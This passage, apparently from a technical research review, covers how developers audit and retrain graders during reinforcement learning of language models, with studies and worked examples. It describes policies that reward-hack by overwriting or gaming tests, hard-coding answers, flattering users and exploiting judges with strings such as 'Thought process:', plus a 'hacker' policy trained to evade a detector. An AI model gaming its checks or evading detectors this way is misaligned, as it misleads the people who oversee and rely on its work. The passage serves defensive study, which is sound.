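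A grader trained only on the expert's scores, with as much data as the largest critique budget, did far worse. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps every time. Critiques without scores taught the grader as much as critiques with scores. One likely reason is that many explanations fit a score of 62, while in a critique the expert names the fault, so the grader can check other outputs for it.

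Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found related evidence in graders that write a critique of two answers and then pick the better one. These graders often pick the right answer for the wrong reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the answer that people preferred, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, and one small model's was flawed 44% of the time. Wang and colleagues then trained a grader with an extra reward for making the same main points as a human critique. Its accuracy rose on all seven benchmarks, but only by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The effect on policies was larger. On average, four LLM judges preferred the policy trained against this grader in 52% of comparisons and the policy trained against a grader without the extra reward in 39%.

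In Ye and Benton's experiments, direct training on stories used roughly 150,000 expert samples, so a 20-fold reduction still leaves about 7,500. At $100 per audit, that would cost $750,000. The 200 audits in the coding example wouldn't be enough for this kind of fine-tuning, but they might be enough for a rubric.

Ye and Benton tested only two tasks, with one or two runs per method. Their experts were language models. On plans, the expert and the policy came from the same company, so the expert's judgments may have been easier to pass on than a human specialist's.

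### Choosing audits for retraining

Audits for retraining don't have to give an unbiased average, so a developer could send experts the outputs that the grader seems to get most wrong. Ye and Benton compared three ways of choosing the few outputs that go into a rubric or serve as worked examples in the grading prompt. The first was to choose at random. The second was to have the grader score each output ten times and choose those whose scores varied most relative to their average. The third was to choose the outputs with the largest gap between the grader's advantage and the expert's.

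Neither targeted method did better than random choice, before or after training changed the policy. Two prompts written from the same outputs differed more in quality than the methods did on average.

This has several plausible explanations. A rubric drawn from ten outputs depends heavily on how it happens to be worded, which could hide a modest advantage from better examples. The largest disagreements also include cases where the expert erred. Opus 4.1's scores for the same story varied between gradings with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points, and choosing the biggest gaps favours stories where this noise was large. Finally, the test measured agreement on ordinary stories, and extreme cases may be of little help in ranking those.

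The test doesn't show that targeting never helps. It covered prompt updates but not fine-tuning, and each method chose from only about 100 candidates. The expert was a language model judging the quality of prose, where disagreements probably come from many small differences in taste. In code, a single exploit could cause most of the largest disagreements, and ten examples of it might be enough to correct the rubric. Finding the largest disagreements still requires an expert score for every candidate, so targeting them reduces the number of critiques used to update the rubric but not the number of audits.

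There is also evidence that choosing carefully which comparisons to label can help. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) chose comparisons using a reward model that tracks its own uncertainty, and updated both that model and the policy as the labels arrived. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary training on 200,000. It also added a small positive nudge to every reward signal, so the tenfold saving can't be credited to the choice of labels alone.

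Auditing randomly chosen outputs is therefore a sensible default for retraining, with some extra audits for suspected exploits. The random audits can also provide an estimate of the policy's true score.

### What repeated rounds achieve

Each update of the grader changes what the policy learns, which changes the outputs that the grader has to judge. The loop settles down only if it reaches a grader that retraining would leave unchanged. Writing $\phi$ for the grader's parameters, such a grader satisfies

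$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}(\phi^*)}\,[\ell(y;\phi)],$$

where $\ell$ is the grader's training loss and $\mathcal{D}(\phi^*)$ is the distribution of outputs from a policy trained against $\phi^*$. An existing theorem guarantees steady progress towards such a point if the loss is well behaved and a small change in the grader causes only a small change in the outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, point out that reinforcement learning generally breaks the second condition, because a small change in the reward can produce a very different policy. In the coding example, a judge that learns to fail edited test files might push the policy into hard-coding the expected answers instead.

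Wolf and colleagues then ran the loop for four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every design. The policy was a small model with 410 million parameters, and most of the graders had 70 million. A much larger reward model took the place of human experts. In each round, it compared two answers from the latest policy on each of 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new grader on these comparisons.

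Repeating the loop helped. When the policy moved far from its starting point, the gold score fell below zero with a grader trained only once, but stayed positive after four rounds under every way of combining the labels. The gains shrank after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every design.

The best results came from training each grader on the labels from all the rounds so far. By the fourth round, that meant 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, and the extra data seems to explain most of the advantage. When Wolf and colleagues kept the total at 1,000 but drew equally from every round, the result was only slightly better than using the newest labels alone. Whether the gain comes from more labels or from a mix of rounds hardly matters to a developer who has already paid for the old audits. Averaging the old graders together, or averaging their scores, helped little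 with small graders and more with larger ones.

Restarting the policy from its original version in every round was the most robust choice. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then its outputs were so uniform that training had little variety to select from. Starting from a policy partway between an earlier and a later version worked better, but it couldn't fix runs that had over-optimised badly.

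Ye and Benton also found over-optimisation difficult to reverse, although their fine-tuned graders were robust enough that training could usually continue from the latest policy. They also tried restarting from the original Qwen3-8B. This recovered the whole gap with the grader from the second or third round, but not with the first-round grader, which had been fine-tuned only on the original policy's outputs. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well near the starting point, but the later ones agreed more closely after several hundred steps of training. A restart takes more computing time but no new audits, so it's attractive when experts are the main expense.

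### Getting more from old labels

If the developer can't afford new audits, it can retrain the grader on the old ones and give more weight to outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) does this with labelled pairs of answers. It multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight, which is the probability of the two answers under the current policy divided by their probability under the starting policy that wrote them. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on pairs that the current policy would write, as long as the starting policy could also have written them. Reweighting matters because a grader of limited size can't be accurate everywhere, so it should be accurate on the outputs it now has to judge.

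The weights become unmanageably large for long texts. If training made every token of two 100-token answers just 5% more likely, the pair's weight would be $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. Ackermann and colleagues' worst-case bound on the grader's error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so weights of up to 10 would require about 100 times as many labels. In practice, they raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns 17,000 into about 1.01. Their language-model experiments therefore tested something very close to ordinary retraining on the same data.

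They retrained the grader after every 100,000 samples the policy trained on, and a large reward model again served as the expert. Summaries from a one-billion-parameter policy beat a reference summary 62.9% of the time with standard training, 71.4% with one retraining and 73.6% with two, averaged over three seeds. Larger models also improved on this task, but the gains on a chatbot task were only about 2 to 4 points.

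Most of the improvement may come from a change to the penalty that keeps the policy near a reference, rather than from the reweighted grader. The penalty initially measures distance from the original policy, but the method resets the reference to the latest policy at each retraining. In a comparison with one seed, standard training won 59.6% of the time. Changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and adding the retrained grader raised it to 68.6%. That last gain of about one point is smaller than the typical variation between seeds, about three points.

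As with debiased IPO, the weights can do nothing about an exploit that appears in none of the 200 audited attempts.

Wang and colleagues reused old expert critiques to score a grader's new ones. They had human critiques for some pairs of answers and scored the grader's critiques of the same pairs against them. A second model learned from these scores to predict scores for pairs without a human critique. It became less accurate as the grader changed if the researchers froze it, but stayed accurate if they updated it at every step. With these updates, the grader did about as well as it did with human critiques for all the pairs. The method needed no new human work, but only because the answers under review stayed the same. A coding policy keeps writing new programs, and an old critique may not apply to them.

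### Withholding reward from suspected exploits

A developer can also leave the grader alone and train a separate model to recognise when the policy is exploiting it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) call this model an auditor in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, but "detector" is a clearer name because no expert reviews its training examples. They first train a "hacker" policy to earn high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. The detector learns to use the reward model's internal activations to tell the hacker's exploits from answers that people preferred. Some of the hacker's high-scoring answers are good, so the method counts an answer as an exploit only if it scores above the human-preferred answer and its activations differ from the rejected answer's in an unusual direction.

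The detector then stays fixed while the real policy trains on the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma},$$

where $A$ is the detector's estimate of the probability that the output is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets how severely it punishes doubt. With $\gamma = 2$, an output with $A = 0.9$ keeps 81% of its reward and one with $A = 0.2$ keeps 4%.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. For the third column, the researchers retrained the reward model once on the hacker's outputs, then trained the policy against it.

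| | Before training | Standard training | Grader retrained once | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gives in when a user disagrees** | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| **Games the visible tests** | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| **Passes held-out tests** | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |
| **Length of responses (tokens)** | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |

The detector reduced exploits more than retraining did, without making the policy worse at the task. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to the detector checking every output during training, whereas retraining the grader is a one-off fix. But the detector was also frozen, so a policy could in principle learn to evade it, and the comparison doesn't include a grader retrained every few hundred steps.

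The detector works best on exploits like those it has seen. Given one genuine answer and one test-gaming exploit, a detector trained on test gaming ranked them correctly 84% of the time. Detectors trained on test gaming and tested on either of the other two problems, or the reverse, scored only 55–62%, where guessing would give 50%. The paper also reports error rates of around 5% for test gaming. These can't come from the same data as the 84%, so they probably describe an easier set. The method needs access to the reward model's activations, and it may miss faults that come from the human preferences themselves.

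Retraining the grader isn't a statistical correction, because it isn't designed to make the reward right on average. In the coding example, a detector that misjudged 5% of good passes and 5% of bad ones would flag 1,425 of the 1,500 bad passes and 275 of the 5,500 good ones. Removing all the reward from flagged passes would lower the average reward to 0.53, below the true success rate of 0.60. The detector also can't restore the reward of the 500 good attempts that failed the tests.

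As a training signal, though, the gated reward would be far better than the raw one. Its main weakness is on tasks the policy can't solve honestly. A cheat that the detector misses 5% of the time gets an average reward of 0.05, while an honest failure gets 0, so training still slightly favours cheating. Giving caught cheats a negative reward, as *Audit Where Hacks Pay* does, would remove that incentive.

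### Running the loop on a small budget

Audits held back for measurement can still train the grader later. Ye and Benton's rubric experiments used about 100 expert samples after every 50 training steps to check whether the policy was still improving, then added those samples to the pool for later updates. A developer can likewise use random audits first to estimate the policy's success rate and the current grader's bias, and then to train the next grader. Choosing the best of 20 rubrics also counts as training the grader, so the developer should measure the chosen rubric's agreement with the experts on new audits.

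The developer should keep old audits in the grader's training data, and record which policy produced each output and how probable the output was under that policy. Logging these probabilities as the policy generates each output takes almost no extra work, and the developer can't reweight the audits later without them.

Training the policy on expert scores for audited outputs and grader scores for the rest is risky if the two use different scales. When Wang and colleagues gave the extra critique-based reward only to examples that had a human critique, the result was worse than not using critiques at all. The developer can instead use audits to retrain the grader or to apply a correctly weighted correction to the reward.

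Since over-optimisation is hard to reverse, the developer should save the original policy and a checkpoint at every check. With 100 audits per check, each estimate of the success rate in the coding example has a standard error of about 4.9 points, and the difference between two checks has a standard error of about 6.9 points. A fall of less than about 14 points could therefore be chance. By the time a decline is clear, the last good checkpoint may be several checks old, so saving only the latest one isn't enough.

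## Checking whether the correction keeps up as the policy changes

An exploit too rare to appear in 200 audits can make up a large share of the policy's outputs a few hundred training steps later.

### How a rare exploit becomes common

Suppose that on some task the starting policy exploits the tests with probability $e$ and passes them in any other way with probability $h$. Under the KL penalty described earlier, the best policy multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, because all passes earn the same reward. The ratio of exploits to other passes therefore stays at $e$ to $h$, however hard the developer optimises. Stronger optimisation removes the failures, and once they are gone the exploit's share of all attempts is

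$$\frac{e}{e+h}.$$

With $e$ at 0.1%, this is 0.2% on a task where $h$ is 50%, and 50% on a task where $h$ is also 0.1%. The difference comes from how often the policy could pass without the exploit.

Now suppose that 80% of the tasks are easy and 20% are hard. At the start, the exploit appears in 0.1% of attempts, and 200 random audits have an 82% chance of missing it. Strong optimisation raises the exploit's share to about 10% of attempts. The growth is easy to overlook at first, because when training has made passes ten times as likely relative to failures, only 1% of attempts at the hard tasks use the exploit. That figure rises to 8% at a hundred times and 33% at a thousand times.

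Actual training doesn't follow the formula exactly. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed plain gradient ascent for a simple policy on a single prompt. If the outputs share no features, an output's logit (the number that sets its probability) grows at a rate equal to the output's current probability times its advantage. When two outputs have the same reward, the logit of the more common one therefore grows faster. As a result, an exploit's share ends up below $e/(e+h)$ if it starts out rarer than the honest passes, and above it if it starts out more common. What a language model learns on one task also carries over to others. Overwriting the test file works the same way on every task, while honest solutions differ, so a general trick probably spreads faster than the single-task formula implies.

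Moya and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which exploits contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the passes, so a larger share tends to speed up their growth. In a small simulated problem, correctness improved along with reward when exploits made up 10% of the initial passes. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tried to predict which exploit a policy would find. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with an LLM judge as the only reward. Some of these judges accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. For each such pattern, the researchers multiplied the rate at which the starting policy produced it by the rate at which the judge accepted it. This product, the pattern's *exposure*, is the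 expected number of rewarded copies per training step. In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge, it started with the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

All 12 runs used hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight tries. On easy problems no pattern spread, even with nearly five times the lowest exposure that led to exploitation on hard ones. This fits the formula. GRPO adds to the effect by scaling rewards within each group, which gives an accepted exploit among seven failures a large advantage. On average, an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

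This prediction has two limits. First, the starting policy hardly ever produced the patterns unprompted (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers planted them in its fine-tuning data. Three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Second, exposure predicted only the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more readily replaced the first one 10 to 130 steps later, although its initial exposure had been too low to raise concern. A developer who audits the starting policy and the judge before training can learn which exploit will probably appear first, but still has to keep auditing during training.

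### The distance a policy can safely travel

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the gold score changes as training goes on. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed reward model as the gold standard and trained other reward models on its labels. They could then compare the two scores at every stage. They measured progress by the KL divergence between the current policy and the initial one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

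$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the cheap reward model and the amount of data behind it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$. The gold score is back at its starting level by the time the policy has gone 2.7 times that distance.

At a given distance, a KL penalty raised the cheap score the policy could reach but didn't measurably raise the gold score. In that experiment, the penalty acted like early stopping and didn't fix the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Developers can't tell from either result where quality will peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier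 research usually took the cheap reward model as given and didn't study how far a policy could safely move based on the preference data behind it.

For a grader that is wrong only about rare outputs, Shang and colleagues proved when the errors stay harmless. Suppose the cheap and true rewards differ only on a set of outputs $\mathcal{Z}$, by at most $\Delta$. Training on either reward gives policies within a total variation distance $\epsilon$ of each other up to time $T$, provided that the starting policy's probability of producing anything in $\mathcal{Z}$ is at most

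$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\,\exp(10B^2T)},$$

where $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector. Total variation distance is the largest possible difference between the two policies' probabilities of any event. With $B$ and $\Delta$ both 1, and a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the starting probability has to be below about 1 in 1,500 for half a unit of training time. For a full unit it has to be below 1 in 220,000. The bound is a sufficient condition and may be very loose. It covers one prompt, a linear policy and exact gradients, but the exponential is a warning that "too rare to matter" depends on how long training lasts.

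The extreme case is a behaviour that the policy never samples. In a toy simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a trait could spread just because it tended to accompany high reward, but not if it appeared in no output.

### The coding agent after an exploit spreads

Suppose training continues until 20% of the coding attempts use an exploit that the tests always pass and experts always fail. The other 80% are exactly as good as before. The tests now pass $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 76\%$ of attempts, and the true success rate is $0.8 \times 0.6 = 48\%$. If the developer corrects the new pass rate with the 200 old audits, none of the methods comes close:

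| Method | Estimated success rate | Apparent change since the old audits |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw pass rate** | 76% | +6 points |
| **Old Rogan–Gladen correction** | 71% | +11 points |
| **Old difference correction** | 66% | +6 points |
| **Old audits at the best weight** | 64% | +4 points |
| **Old audits alone** | 60% | None |
| **Truth** | 48% | −12 points |

Every method that uses the new grades reports a decline as an improvement. Each one assumes that something about the grader or the policy has stayed the same, but the exploit has changed all of the things they assume are fixed. The difference correction's 95% interval runs from about 60% to 72%, so the stated margin of error does not reveal the problem.

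Fresh audits correct the estimate. In 200 new audits, the developer should expect 88 good passes, 64 bad passes, 8 good fails and 40 bad fails. The grader's bias is now $(64-8)/200 = 28$ points, and subtracting that from its 76% pass rate gives a corrected estimate of 48%. Detecting the problem takes far fewer audits, because 20 fresh ones have only about a 1% chance of including no exploits.

Fresh audits can't make the grader as useful as it was, though. The correlation between tests and experts falls from 0.58 to 0.35, and the share of variance that the automated grades remove falls from 34% to 12%. At the best weight, combining 200 audits with the automated grades is now as precise as using about 228 audits alone, down from 298. The plain difference estimator has a standard error of 3.8 points, compared with 3.5 from the audits alone. The rule for the most cost-effective audit rate now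 gives 100%, because the rate at which tests and experts disagree (0.36) is higher than the variance of the gold labels (0.25). Recalibrating the grader first brings the audit rate back to about 8%, but the automated grades then save only 10% of the budget, down from 31%.

Repairing the grader would be better. If the developer can write a check that fails every attempt using the exploit, the correlation rises to 0.69, higher than before the shift, because the check scores a fifth of all attempts exactly right.

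### Why reweighting old audits doesn't help

A developer might hope to avoid new audits by giving the old ones importance weights, which would make the estimated bias

$$\widehat{\text{Bias}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,(F_i - Y_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x_i)}.$$

This works only if the old policy could produce everything the new one does, a condition statisticians call *overlap*. If the old policy never used the exploit, there are no examples of it to weight more heavily.

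Reweighting can also fail when overlap technically holds but the old policy rarely used the exploit. Suppose it did so in 0.1% of attempts. An exploit now has a weight of 200 and everything else a weight of about 0.8. In 82% of cases, the 200 old audits include no exploits, so the estimated bias is about 8 points and the estimated success rate is 68%, even further from the truth than the unweighted correction. In another 16% of cases, they include exactly one, which adds 100 points to the estimated bias and makes the estimated success rate −32%. The estimates average to the correct 48%, but no single set of audits gives an estimate near it. The standard error is about 45 points, and by the usual measure of effective sample size, the 200 old audits are about as informative as five new ones.

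This calculation assumes that the developer knows how likely each policy is to use the exploit. With real texts, the weights become unmanageable, as they did in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments. Even a few updates can cause problems. Xiaomi trained its *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) models on outputs from a policy only about four updates old, but still ignored any token whose probability ratio fell outside a range that was initially 0.2 to 5.

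### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

A developer who audits a few outputs after every update will want to keep checking whether the grader's bias has changed. Ordinary significance tests are unreliable when repeated this way. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests.

A betting scheme avoids this. The developer starts with an imaginary \$1 and, before each fresh audit, bets that the grader's bias has risen above 10 points. Let $D$ be the grader's score minus the expert's verdict, which is 1 for a bad pass, −1 for a good fail and 0 when they agree. Each audit multiplies the money by

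$$1 + b\,(D - 0.10),$$

where $b$ is the size of the bet. If the bias is still 10 points or less, the money doesn't grow on average. By a result known as Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches \$20 is then at most 5%, however often the developer looks. Statisticians call the running total an *e-process*.

With $b = 0.5$, a bad pass multiplies the money by 1.45, an agreement by 0.95 and a good fail by 0.45. On the shifted policy, where 32% of attempts are bad passes, the money would take about 55 audits to reach \$20. The 10-point figure is an estimate with a standard error of about 3 points, so the developer should leave some slack. Testing against 15 points instead would take about 100 audits.

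Another drawback of a fixed bet is that it loses about 2.5% per audit while nothing has changed, so a long quiet spell would leave too little money to react quickly. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, sets each bet from the earlier results, so the bets shrink towards zero when nothing seems to be changing.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed policy

Li's paper addresses the possibility that the judge changes too. Many companies use a cheap judge on every output and a stronger LLM judge, in place of experts, on a sample. If the provider updates the strong judge without notice, scores can fall even though the product is no worse. Li therefore keeps a fixed set of human-labeled items, has the strong judge rescore one of them at regular intervals, and runs a second betting test on the gap between its scores and the labels. Because the items and labels don't change, only a change in the judge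 can move that gap.

Li tested whether periodically rescoring a fixed set of items could detect a change in the judge. Partway through a simulated stream of 1,200 outputs, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 fixed items and one rescored after every five new outputs, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection typically took about 500 outputs. With 50 fixed items and one rescored after every 20 outputs, the method detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs. A rolling z-test, which Li describes as the industry default, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of assistant answers where nothing had changed.

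Li also tested a stricter scoring prompt because, unlike a more lenient one, it can trigger an alarm about falling quality. The ordinary monitor may then attribute the drop to the product before the fixed items reveal a change in the judge. Li's rule attributes the drop to the judge if the fixed items raise their alarm first, or within a set window of outputs after the ordinary monitor's alarm. With a window of 300 outputs, the rule was correct in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 120 on summaries. In a harsher simulated change, with too few rescorings and a short window, it wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

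The experiments also show that pooling can hide a local drop in quality. Li simulated a mild drop, undetectable by the cheap judge, on one topic and one scoring criterion. A monitor that pooled all topics missed it whether the strong judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the outputs, but separate monitors for each topic detected it. A coding exploit that works only on database tasks would be just as easy to miss in an overall average. Separate monitors need stricter thresholds, however. With 20 kinds of task, each bet has to reach \$400 instead of \$20 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, which takes about twice as many audits of the affected kind.

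Fixed items can never reveal a new exploit. If the developer reran the tests on the 200 original attempts, the bias would still be 10 points, while on the current policy it is 28. The two kinds of check complement each other:

| What changed | Grader's error on fixed items | Grader's error on fresh audits |
|---|---|---|
| **The grader** | Changes | Changes |
| **The policy, through a new exploit** | Stays the same | Changes |
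| **The experts' standard** | Stays the same until experts relabel the items | Changes |

When the developer finds a new exploit, they should add a few examples of it to the fixed set, so that they will notice if a later version of the grader starts passing it again.

### Audits in actual training runs

Xiaomi audited attempts regularly while training its largest MiMo-V2.6 model, which has about a trillion parameters and used roughly 25,000 attempts at coding and other tasks per training step. Before training, an AI agent searched the coding environments for exploits, and the team fixed them and repeated the search until the agent found none. The audits during training were still needed because a changing policy may discover shortcuts that the search missed. On many of the coding tasks, a grading agent also compared each group of attempts and gave no reward to those that had clearly copied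 a leaked or published solution. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training.

That figure comes from Xiaomi's own detector, so it is a lower bound. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, likewise describes its own audit results as a lower bound because the audits catch only exploits that leave traces. Even 2% of 25,000 is up to 500 attempts per step. Separate reviews at Xiaomi found that policies trained without the grading agent increasingly suppressed errors, relaxed validation and added speculative code to pass the tests. These changes don't involve leaked answers, but a project maintainer might well reject them.

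Moya and colleagues used fresh audits while training a small model on a digit-replacement task. They audited a random share of the accepted answers and pushed the policy away from the exploits they found, after removing the part of this push that would have slowed the growth of the pass rate. Ordinary training ended with 2.2% correct answers, compared with 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. Their guarantee requires the audits to cover the exploits that the policy is currently producing. The schedule is also expensive, since auditing a quarter of the coding example's 7,000 passes would take 1,750 audits per batch.

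Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model at every step without new labels. The reward model takes the policy's internal activations as input and trains on the outputs it scored highest and lowest. The method raised the policy's win rate on a chatbot benchmark by about 5 to 8 points. But if the reward model scores an exploit highest, the update treats the exploit as the better answer. The activations are also part of the training record, and Moya and colleagues proved that the record alone isn't enough to identify which passes are wrong.

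### Errors that carry over between rounds

When a developer retrains on each round's audits, a chance error in one round changes the policy, which changes the outputs that experts audit in the next round. This is an example of *performativity*, in which a model's predictions change the data it later learns from. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) worked out the resulting uncertainty in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, and Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in a longer paper of the same title, extended the work to systems that generate their own training data.

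With a single parameter, the idea is simple. Each round adds its own sampling error, with variance $\sigma^2$, and passes on a fraction $m$ of the previous round's error. After many rounds the variance is

$$\sigma^2(1 + m^2 + m^4 + \dots) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-m^2}.$$

The confidence interval should cover the point that the loop would reach with unlimited audits in every round. An ordinary interval includes only $\sigma^2$, so a nominal 95% interval covers that point about 91% of the time if $m$ is 0.5, and only 61% of the time if $m$ is 0.9. Gao, Wen and colleagues also found substantial undercoverage in their experiments. Both papers adapt prediction-powered inference to this setting, choosing the weight on the cheap labels again in each round.

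The theory assumes the same conditions as the theorem about repeated retraining, and Wolf and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning generally violates them. The method for estimating $m$ requires changing each parameter slightly, one at a time, and collecting new data, which is feasible for a tax rate but not for a language model.

A developer who only wants the current policy's success rate can ignore the inherited error. Fresh audits are a random sample of that policy's outputs, however it was trained, so the usual confidence interval is valid. The inherited error matters for claims about the training method, such as that it reliably produces a policy with a 60% success rate.

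### How often to audit again

A fixed audit schedule is hard to choose because exploits can appear at very different points in training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave an LLM judge a known weakness, such as a bonus for self-praise or for certain words, and trained a small model against it. They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which two measures both crossed a threshold: the gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring outputs that used the trick. Exploitation began in six of eight settings, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. It began sooner for tricks that tended to accompany good answers early in training. After exploitation began, use of the trick grew by at least 40% within 100 steps in all but one of the six settings. With audits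 every 500 steps, the first audit in all six settings would have come after exploitation had begun.

For gradual drift, a developer can derive a schedule from the speed at which the grader's bias changes. Huang and colleagues bound a fixed reward model's error by a constant plus a multiple of the shift in the policy. In the same spirit, suppose the bias changes by at most $L$ per training step, and the budget allows $a$ audits per step on average. The developer audits $a\Delta$ outputs every $\Delta$ steps. Just before the next batch, the mean squared error of the correction is at most

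$$\frac{\sigma^2}{a\Delta} + L^2\Delta^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the grader's error. The first term is sampling error, and the second comes from the correction going out of date. The sum is smallest at

$$\Delta = \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{2aL^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Suppose the coding agent's bias grew from 10 to 28 points over 400 steps, and the budget is 200 audits per 400 steps. With $\sigma^2$ around 0.24, the best schedule is 53 audits about every 106 steps. The typical error just before the next batch is then about 8 points, compared with 18 for a single batch of 200 every 400 steps. If the bias changed eight times as fast, the best schedule for the same budget would have batches four times as often. Estimates of $L$, the rate at which the bias changes, are rough because the difference between two batches of 200 audits has a standard error of about 5 points.

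New exploits don't grow at a steady rate, so they need a different calculation. If $n$ random audits find no exploit, the developer can be 95% confident that its share is below about $3/n$. If the share doubles every $H$ steps, it will stay below a tolerance $\tau$ for at least

$$H \log_2\!\left(\frac{\tau n}{3}\right)$$

steps. With 200 audits and a tolerance of 5%, that is 1.7 doublings. Doubling the number of audits buys only one more doubling, while 60 audits or fewer give no assurance at all. The cheapest plan is about $8.2/\tau$ audits per batch, which here means 163 audits every 1.4 doublings.

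A developer can't measure the doubling time of an undiscovered exploit, but can estimate it from the task's pass rate, which the automated grades already provide. In the idealised model behind $e/(e+h)$, all passing outputs on a task grow by the same factor, so the exploit grows as fast as the pass rate. If the pass rate on hard tasks rises from 2% to 4%, any exploit there has probably doubled as well. A general trick may spread faster than honest solutions, so it would be prudent to audit after every doubling instead of every 1.4 doublings. A pass rate can go from 1% to 100% in fewer than seven doublings, so this schedule would take about 1,100 audits over the whole run, or \$110,000 at \$100 each.

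Auditing passes on hard tasks could greatly reduce the number of audits needed to find an exploit. Suppose hard tasks make up 20% of attempts and the policy passes 10% of them, so that these passes are 2% of all attempts. An exploit that occurs in 1.5% of all attempts, and only among these passes, would account for three-quarters of them. Auditing three of these passes would give a more than 95% chance of finding it, whereas random sampling of all attempts would need 200 audits. The results of Lyu and colleagues support auditing these passes first, but their exploits were planted and their policy was small, so the developer should still audit some other attempts at random.

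The developer should also keep auditing when pass rates are flat. In those experiments, the later takeovers happened when one exploit already dominated the outputs and a pattern that the judge accepted more often replaced it. Such a takeover can change the policy's behavior while barely moving the pass rate. A minimum schedule, such as one batch every 100 steps, would catch it.
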